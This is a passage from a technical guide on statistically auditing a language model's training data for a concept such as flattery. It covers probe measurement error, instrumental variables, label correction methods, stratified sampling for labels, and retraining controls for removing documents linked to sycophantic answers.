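A judge that ignores exclamation marks would be a much better instrument. Its score, $X + e_2$, has covariance $\beta$ with the outcome and covariance 1 with the flawed probe's score, so the estimate is correct whatever $\gamma$ is. Using the flawed probe as the instrument for the judge instead gives $\beta + 0.75\gamma$, or $2.5\beta$ if $\gamma = 2\beta$. Averaging the two estimates would then give a biased result.

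A gap between the two estimates can also mean that the scores have different units. With a third score, the auditor can avoid this ambiguity by using the second and third scores separately as instruments for the first. Both slopes are then in the first score's units and should agree. If they don't, at least one instrument is invalid. Agreement is less informative, because all three scores may share an error.

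Two probes with unrelated sampling errors will still have slightly correlated errors by chance, and scoring more documents doesn't reduce this correlation. If the noise is equal across 4,096 dimensions, the correlation is typically about 0.016, positive or negative. If 41 of the dimensions carry half of the variance, as in the earlier example, it is about 0.15. A correlation of that size would move the estimate in the numerical case above from 1 to about 0.91 or 1.11. A confidence interval that accounts only for the sampling of documents leaves out this uncertainty. Repeating the split of the labelled examples several times would give a rough idea of its size.

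*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) is an example of choosing the wrong pair. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, rated how much AI could assist with the tasks in different occupations. Using Sonnet's ratings as the instrument for Haiku's raised the estimated effect on wages from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper recommends pairing models from the same family because they agree more. Haiku's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with Sonnet's, compared with 0.41 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a small sample of 114 tasks.

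Shared errors would also produce high agreement. Suppose that 41 percent of the variance in Haiku's ratings comes from the true concept, 36 percent from errors common to both Claude models, and 23 percent from Haiku's own errors. If Sonnet's ratings have the same make-up, these figures reproduce both correlations. Ordinary regression would recover 0.41 of the true effect, and using Sonnet's ratings as an instrument would raise this to 0.41/0.77 = 0.53. The estimate would grow by 30 percent, much as the real one did, but would still be little more than half the true effect. GPT-4o-mini may be noisier, but noise in an instrument makes the estimate less precise and doesn't bias it.

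Searching the activations automatically for an instrument doesn't avoid the problem. In *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) trained a network to extract instruments from a dataset's own features. They warn that if the data contain no true instrument, the network's output isn't guaranteed to be one.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it is only slightly related to the first probe's score. The denominator of the estimate is then close to zero, so small chance variations in the denominator change the estimate a lot. Suppose an auditor compares 50 data sources, and the true correlation between the two probes' scores is 0.3. The correlation in the data could easily be 0.15 or 0.45, and with the same numerator, a correlation of 0.15 would give an estimate three times as large as a correlation of 0.45.

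Researchers measure an instrument's strength with the first-stage F-statistic. They divide the estimated link between the instrument and the first score by its standard error, then square the result. F would be about 6 for the 50 sources and about 9,900 for 100,000 independent documents with the same correlation. But documents from the same source tend to resemble one another, and Lal and colleagues found that researchers often overestimate an instrument's strength by ignoring this kind of clustering. A large F, such as Espinal Maya's 111,917, is also not evidence that the exclusion restriction holds.

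Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, are fairly relaxed about weak instruments when there is only one, because the confidence interval usually widens as the instrument weakens. The usual 95 percent interval misses the truth more than 10 percent of the time only if the instrument is weak and the errors in the two stages of the calculation have a correlation above 0.76. For a noisy variable with reliability $\lambda$, they show that the square of this correlation is at most

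$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the first score's variance that the instrument explains. With a reliability of 0.65 and a weak instrument, the correlation can't be much above 0.59, which is safe. A probe with a reliability of 0.3 has no such guarantee, since its limit is at least 0.84, although the correlation only gets that high if the outcome has almost no other causes.

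A common rule is to proceed only if the first-stage F-statistic exceeds 10. Angrist and Kolesár show that this tends to make the bias worse, because the samples that pass are often those in which the instrument happened to correlate with the error. Two scores of one concept should correlate positively, so a better rule is to discard the analysis if they don't. This roughly halves the median bias without making the confidence intervals less reliable.

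If the instrument may be very weak, an auditor can use an Anderson–Rubin interval. For each candidate slope $b$, the auditor tests whether the second score is related to $Y - bW_1$, and keeps the values for which the test detects no relationship. The interval is valid however weak the instrument is. It is 15 to 32 percent longer than the usual interval when F is 16, and infinitely long when F is below about 4.

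### Why flags break the method

The algebra holds only if the first score's error is unrelated to the true concept, which is impossible for an imperfect yes-or-no flag of a yes-or-no concept. Let $\Delta_1$ be the flag's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The flag's average value rises by only $\Delta_1$ when the concept is present, so the denominator is $\Delta_1$ times its correct value and the estimate is $\beta/\Delta_1$.

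In the running example, $\Delta_1$ is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the estimate is $1.18\beta$. This is far closer to the true effect, $\beta$, than the $0.153\beta$ from an ordinary regression, but it is still too large, and adding documents won't correct it. If the first flag caught only 55 percent of the documents with the concept, the estimate would be double the true effect. A better instrument wouldn't help, since $\Delta_1$ depends only on the first flag. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment* (2015) likewise rules out repeated measurements as instruments in its framework for yes-or-no treatments.

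If the first probe's score is continuous and has classical error, a judge's yes-or-no answer can serve as its instrument, because the answer's relation to the truth cancels out of the instrumental-variable ratio. An auditor with a probe score and a judge's flag should therefore put the score in the regression and use the flag as the instrument.

### Three flags and no trusted labels

With three or more flags, an auditor can estimate the error rates themselves, even if nobody knows the true label of any document. Suppose that the three flags err independently once the true label is known. Let $p$ be the share of documents with the concept. The covariance of flags $j$ and $k$ is then

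$$C_{jk} = \Delta_j \Delta_k\, p(1-p).$$

Let $K$ be the average product of all three flags' deviations from their means, which works out as $\Delta_1\Delta_2\Delta_3\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$. The unknown $\Delta$s cancel from the following ratio:

$$\frac{K^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 4.$$

If all three flags have the error rates of the running example, each covariance is 0.00715 and $K$ is 0.00596. The ratio is 97, so $p(1-p) = 1/101$ and $p$ is 1 percent, the correct value. The covariances then give $\Delta_1 = 0.85$. Each flag is positive for 5.85 percent of the documents, and subtracting $p\Delta_1$ leaves the false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

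The equations have a second solution with "flattering" and "not flattering" swapped. To choose between the two solutions, the auditor has to assume that at least one flag is positive more often for flattering documents than for others.

Egami and Shin generalize established results of this kind. Their method lets each label's error rates vary with the features of the text and with the outcome. The labels' errors must be independent only among documents with the same true label, features and outcome. The method can therefore handle differential error, and it can handle documents that are hard for every labeller as long as the recorded features capture the difficulty. Every label must also be informative, and both classes must occur.

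They then rescale each flag by its estimated error rates:

$$M_j = \frac{\text{flag}_j - \text{false-alarm rate}_j}{\Delta_j}.$$

In the running example, $M_j$ is 1.118 for a flagged document and −0.059 for an unflagged one. It averages 1 over the documents with the concept and 0 over the rest. In a simple regression, the true slope is the covariance of $M_j$ with the outcome, divided by $p(1-p)$. Dividing by the variance of $M_j$ would reintroduce the shrinkage. Egami and Shin combine three flags as $M_1M_2 + M_1M_3 + M_2M_3 - 2M_1M_2M_3$, which has the same averages but is less sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated error rates.

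Three flags are too few to test independence, because their eight possible patterns provide only seven independent frequencies, and all seven are needed to estimate the seven unknowns ($p$ and two error rates per flag). Four flags provide 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the auditor can check whether the fitted model reproduces the observed patterns. The auditor can also check whether different sets of three flags give consistent estimates. Passing these tests doesn't prove independence. If every labeller mistakes exclamation marks for flattery, their flags may agree for that reason, and the method may treat exclamation marks as the concept.

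In a simulation based on political advertisements, where the labels' errors were independent, the 95 percent intervals from three labels contained the true value 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for intervals from a majority vote of the same labels.

Results were less clear-cut when Egami and Shin used real labels, which GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4 produced for 1,412 online complaints in China. They estimated how accusations of wrongdoing affected whether officials reported a complaint upward. Experts had also labelled every complaint, and their labels gave a benchmark estimate of −1.04. The new method gave −0.84 without using the expert labels, while regressions using one model's labels gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39. In repeated resamples, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the benchmark 86 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 57 percent for the single-model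 regressions. Two of the three sets of labels came from the same model family, which may partly explain why the method's coverage was below 95 percent.

Egami and Shin advise treating labels with related errors as one group and using at least three groups. For an audit, several probes on one model's activations could form the first group, a judge model from a different family the second, and human readers who can't see the other labels the third. If the probes were trained on the judge's labels, the judge belongs in the first group.

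### Corrected effects and removal lists

Using the second probe as an instrument corrects the estimated effect but doesn't change any document's score. In the numerical example, the slope rises from 0.6 to 1, but an auditor who removes the highest-scoring 10 percent still removes the same documents. The corrected slope can help the auditor decide whether flattery has a large enough effect to be worth removing. To find the flattering documents more accurately, the auditor needs better scores, such as the average of the two probes' scores.

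The auditor should still use the uncorrected slope to predict from the scores what removing those documents would do, because that slope already accounts for the noise in the scores.

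## How can an audit test its own conclusions?

An auditor can measure a probe's errors directly, instead of making assumptions about them, by using careful labels for a random sample of the training documents. The auditor can also use these labels to correct an estimated effect. Only retraining can show whether removing documents would change the model, and that test needs its own controls.

### Correcting a probe with trusted labels

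Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the documents carry a concept. The probe makes a prediction $g_i$ for each of the $N$ documents. People read a random sample $L$ of $n$ documents and record the true label $T_i$, which is 1 or 0. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average prediction over all documents and add the average error in the labelled sample:

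$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L}(T_i - g_i)$$

In the running example, the probe flags 5.85 percent of the documents. A random sample of 1,000 documents contains on average 49.5 false alarms and one miss, so the second term is about −4.85 percent. Adding the two terms gives the correct estimate of 1 percent. The method needs no assumptions about the probe's errors and also gives valid confidence intervals for regression coefficients.

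However, this estimate is less precise than one that ignores the probe. The corrected share has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points because the number of false alarms varies between samples, while the share among the 1,000 labels alone has a standard error of 0.31 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the predictions by a weight that depends on their quality. The best weight here, 0.153, lowers the standard error to 0.29 points. Replacing the flags with the calibrated probabilities 0.154 and 0.001 has the same effect.

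Even then, the probe saves few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by about $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. In the running example, $R^2$ is 13 percent, so 870 labels with the probe are as informative as 1,000 without it. If half the documents carried the concept, the same probe would reduce the number of labels needed by 72 percent.

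Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to documents with different chances of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the auditor selects document $i$ for labelling, and let $S_i$ be 1 if the auditor does select it. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) replaces each prediction with

$$\tilde T_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(T_i - g_i).$$

If $\pi_i$ is 0.01, the auditor multiplies the error on a labelled document by 100, so that it also represents similar documents that nobody read. The average of $\tilde T_i$ over all the samples the auditor might have drawn equals $T_i$, however bad the prediction is. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) notes that the results therefore stay unbiased even when the automatic labels have arbitrary biases, as long as the auditor knows the selection probabilities. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications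 to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey sampling and the statistics of missing data.

Much of the software assumes that the noisy label is the outcome of a regression, whereas in an audit the concept is usually the explanatory variable. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, list six packages, of which only two (dsl and pspa) correct errors in both. For a single yes-or-no concept and an outcome $Y$, a short calculation gives the corrected effect:

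$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum \tilde T_i Y_i}{\sum \tilde T_i} - \frac{\sum (1-\tilde T_i)\, Y_i}{\sum (1-\tilde T_i)}.$$

This is the difference in average outcome between documents with and without the concept. With enough labels, the estimate is right even if the probe's errors are differential, because $\tilde T_i$ averages to the true label whatever the document's outcome. As with Egami and Shin's rescaled flags, an ordinary regression on $\tilde T_i$ would shrink the estimated effect again. The estimate is also imprecise for a rare concept. A random sample of 1,000 documents contains only about ten with the concept, and most of the information about its effect comes from those ten.

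An auditor shouldn't use the same labels to train a probe and to measure its errors, because a probe tends to make fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones. Setting some labels aside avoids this problem but leaves fewer for each purpose. An auditor can instead divide the labels into folds and predict the labels in each fold with a probe trained on the others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a method of this kind and finds it consistently more powerful than setting labels aside. An auditor who compares several layers or cut-offs also needs fresh labels for the final estimate, as Fang and colleagues advise for researchers who compare several prompts.

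All these methods assume the trusted labels are correct. If the readers also mistake politeness for flattery, the corrected estimate measures the effect of everything they label as flattery, including some polite text. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses errors in human labels, but it too requires knowing the probability that each example is selected for an audit.

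### Are human labels alone better?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often automatic labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. The study used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A false positive was a statistically significant difference in the automatic labels that the complete human labels did not show.

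Without correction, false positives occurred in 30 to 38 percent of cases, although the nominal rate was 5 percent. Adding some human labels without a correction didn't solve the problem. Design-based supervised learning reduced the rate considerably. A related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to the nominal level with only 100 human labels. It selects more of the documents that the language model probably got wrong for human labeling and adjusts how much weight the automatic labels get.

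Both corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10 percent. With 1,000 human labels alone, the average of the two error rates was about 20 percent, lower than for any method that used a language model.

This is a strong reason to collect more human labels, but not to abandon correction. The researchers counted errors in conclusions about statistical significance, so a small change in an estimate near the threshold could make a correct conclusion wrong. The language models they used were GPT-4o and others from the same generation or slightly later.

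In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used newer models and measured the size of the errors in regression coefficients. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, then compared using those probabilities with using only the most likely category. The three datasets covered hate speech, protest events and opinion in news. Design-based supervised learning beat human labels alone for every model and dataset, with either the probabilities or the most likely category as input.

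When the researchers added human labels, keeping the probabilities instead of single categories reduced the typical error in all nine comparisons. The reduction was 3 to 21 percent with direct correction and 0.6 to 4 percent with design-based supervised learning. Without human labels, probabilities were better in only five of the nine. On hate speech and protest events, direct correction of the single categories was worse than human labels alone for every model, much like the unweighted correction in the running example.

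None of this work used concept probes, but a probe's score already has many levels, so turning it into a yes-or-no flag before the correction discards information in the same way.

### Which documents to label

The auditor also needs to know how many documents with the concept the probe misses. In the running example it misses 100, about 0.1 percent of the unflagged documents, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents contains about one on average. Roughly a third of such samples contain none, which would lead the auditor to estimate that the probe misses nothing. If the sample contains one, the estimate is 94 missed documents, and if it contains three, the estimate is 282.

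The auditor can get better estimates by dividing the unflagged documents into bands by score and labeling a larger share of those just below the cut-off, where most of the misses should be. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of documents labeled in each band proportional to the band's size times the standard deviation of the true labels within it. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) derives the rule for rare events.

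With the normal scores from the earlier cut-off example, 1,000 labels would divide as follows:

| Band of unflagged documents | Documents | With the concept | Labels | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 5,000 | 50 | 242 | 2.4 |
| Next | 9,931 | 31 | 272 | 0.9 |
| Lower | 29,717 | 17 | 344 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 49,502 | 2 | 142 | 0.005 |

The auditor estimates the number of misses by multiplying the share found in each band by the band's size and adding the results. The standard error is 65 documents, compared with 97 for a random sample. A random sample would need about 2,200 labels to bring its error down to 65. An error of 65 is still large when the true number is 100, so a precise estimate of recall for a rare concept will take several thousand labels.

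The auditor can also vary each example's chance of selection smoothly with its score. In a test on monitoring a classifier, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) found that sampling in proportion to the square root of the score was about 12 times as efficient as random sampling. The versions of band sampling it tested hardly helped. Neyman allocation gives the same square-root rule for very narrow bands if the scores are calibrated probabilities, because the standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no label is close to the square root of its probability.

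The auditor should label some documents in the lowest score band, even though they expect to find nothing there. Each example found in that band would stand for about 350 documents. Finding one would be very unlikely if the scores behaved as assumed, so it would suggest a blind spot, such as flattery of code that a dictionary feature has absorbed. Picking typical documents by hand is no substitute for random selection. Singh shows that even a fixed rule for choosing each cluster's representatives doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

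### Controls for a retraining check

Removing a list of documents makes the dataset smaller and changes its mix of subjects, and retraining adds random variation. The basic control is to remove the same number of random documents and otherwise train in the same way. Rosser and Lee needed this comparison to see that most of their targeted removals did no better than random ones.

The auditor needs to train each version several times with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and other random choices. Suppose the rate of sycophantic answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and targeted removal lowers it by 3 points more than random removal does. The auditor would need about 16 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. If the difference were 6 points, about four runs of each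 would be enough. Using more test questions per model reduces the noise in each measured rate, but not the real differences between runs.

Auditors can test whether their method would find a real cause by planting a known one in the training data as a positive control. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset and 50 about abortion. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the result raised its rate of negative answers by 40 and 60 percent, although each test had only ten questions. Their attribution method, f-INE, ranked more than 60 percent of the Biden documents in its top fifth, compared with 44 percent for an existing method, LESS. The planted documents should be about as subtle as the suspected ones, because finding more obvious documents is weak evidence that the audit can find the suspected ones.

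Another control is a probe with shuffled labels. The auditor takes the texts used to build the probe, swaps each label between "concept" and "no concept" with probability one half, and computes the direction again. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used this control for four persona vectors at five stages of training. Adding the shuffled directions to the activations barely changed the model's behaviour, and neither did adding random directions. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as the shuffled ones.

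That experiment tested steering rather than data removal. To test removal, the auditor would score the training data with several shuffled probes, then remove the top-scoring documents for each probe and retrain. A shuffled probe is a stricter control than a random direction because its errors lie mostly along the directions in which real activations vary most. These runs would show whether removing any unusual set of documents has the same effect as removing the real probe's top documents.

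Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal whether a probe relies on a spurious feature. If the flattering examples are full of exclamation marks, shuffling also breaks the link between exclamation marks and the labels, so a probe that mostly detects exclamation marks will still beat probes trained on shuffled labels. To test for this, the auditor can remove the same number of documents that have exclamation marks but no flattery. The auditor must measure sycophancy without using the same probe. If sycophancy falls just as much, removing flattery is probably not why the original removal worked.

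### Noise between training runs

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, each often half the size of the full set. For each subset, the method predicts the trained model's output on a test example. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over test examples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows how training noise lowers this score and how to correct it.

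Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs, so researchers usually average over $R$ seeds. This divides the noise variance by $R$ but doesn't remove it. The ordinary correlation becomes

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{variance between seeds}}{\text{variance between subsets}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a noise-to-signal ratio, not a reliability as in the earlier formulas. The reliability of the averaged output is $1/(1+\lambda/R)$, so this is the attenuation formula for correlations with noise in one variable. Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for three models, which gives these multipliers:

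| Dataset and model | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2 articles, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI question answering, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, the random seed mattered more than which half of the data the model saw. With one seed per subset, even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48, and testing more subsets wouldn't raise that score.

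The correction needs at least two seeds per subset. It estimates the noise from the differences between seeds, subtracts the noise that remains after averaging, and recalculates the correlation with the smaller variance. Suppose two-seed averages have a variance of 10 across subsets and the variance between seeds is 8. The noise left in the averages is 8/2 = 4, so the signal variance is 6. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × √(10/6) = 0.39. The basic algorithm returns a correlation of zero if the estimated signal variance is zero or negative, and it keeps all results between −1 and 1.

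With a fixed number of retrainings, averaging over more seeds per subset leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove that the error bound for plain averaging shrinks with the cube root of the number of retrainings, while the bound for the corrected score shrinks with the square root. Eight times as many retrainings would halve the first bound and reduce the second by a factor of about 2.8.

In experiments, the correction with two seeds reproduced the usual five-seed score as accurately as direct averaging did, and it needed two to five times fewer retrainings. Training noise still attenuates the five-seed score somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds estimated the score without training noise with much less bias than averaging over 20 seeds did.

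Researchers also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. If the true rank correlation is 0.5 and the variables are jointly normal, ten subsets give an average estimate of about 0.46. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it. The attribution scores are also noisy, so researchers average scores from several models. Results from two such models (five for one noisier method) predicted the performance of larger groups of models to within 0.008.

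These tests used small models and no concept probes. Even in a probe-based audit, a method that scores well at predicting the effect of training on random halves of the data may not predict the effect of removing a carefully chosen list. And if the test uses the probe's own reading as the output, and the probe responds to exclamation marks instead of the intended concept, a method can score well by predicting the model's use of exclamation marks.

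An average over seeds can also hide important differences between training runs. Suppose that after one filter, 20 percent of a model's answers are sycophantic in all five runs, while after another, the rate is 10 percent in four runs and 60 percent in the fifth. The averages are equal, but with the second filter, a developer who releases a single model risks releasing one with the 60 percent rate. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary sharply between runs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, ordinary influence functions can approximate these changes in the distribution even when the loss has more than one lowest point.

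f-INE treats influence as a hypothesis test. It measures how easily one could tell models trained with a document from models trained without it, and expresses the answer as the distance $\mu$ between two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. With $\mu = 1$, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would notice the removal 26 percent of the time, and with $\mu = 3$, 91 percent of the time.

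To avoid hundreds of retrainings, Panda and colleagues' method, f-INE, estimates $\mu$ from gradients at many points in a single training run. Its scores varied 64 percent less across three seeds, relative to their average, than those from LESS. However, f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the largest result, which will tend to exaggerate weak influences. Variation within one run may also differ from variation between runs, so f-INE can help choose which documents to check by retraining but can't replace that check.

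### An order of checks

An auditor can do the first three checks below without retraining, and should fix any problems they reveal before running the rest. If the planted control fails, the auditor should stop, because a failed removal afterwards would provide no evidence about the suspected documents.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refit the probe on new examples and compare the scores | Sampling error in the probe direction | Spurious features and labelling mistakes common to all the examples |
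| 2. Label documents from every score band, with the scores and outcomes hidden from the readers | False alarms, misses, and kinds of document that the probe misjudges | The readers' own mistakes and very rare blind spots |
| 3. Recalculate the effect with the trusted labels | Attenuation and differential error | Other causes that tend to accompany the concept |
| 4. Plant documents with a known effect and run the whole audit | A method too weak to find or remove a cause | Failure on subtler documents |
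| 5. Compare targeted with random removal over several seeds | A list that matters no more than a random one | Why the removal worked |
| 6. Repeat the removal with shuffled probes | An effect that almost any probe direction would produce | Spurious features |
| 7. Remove documents that have a suspected spurious feature but not the concept | A behaviour that the spurious feature teaches | Spurious features that nobody suspected |
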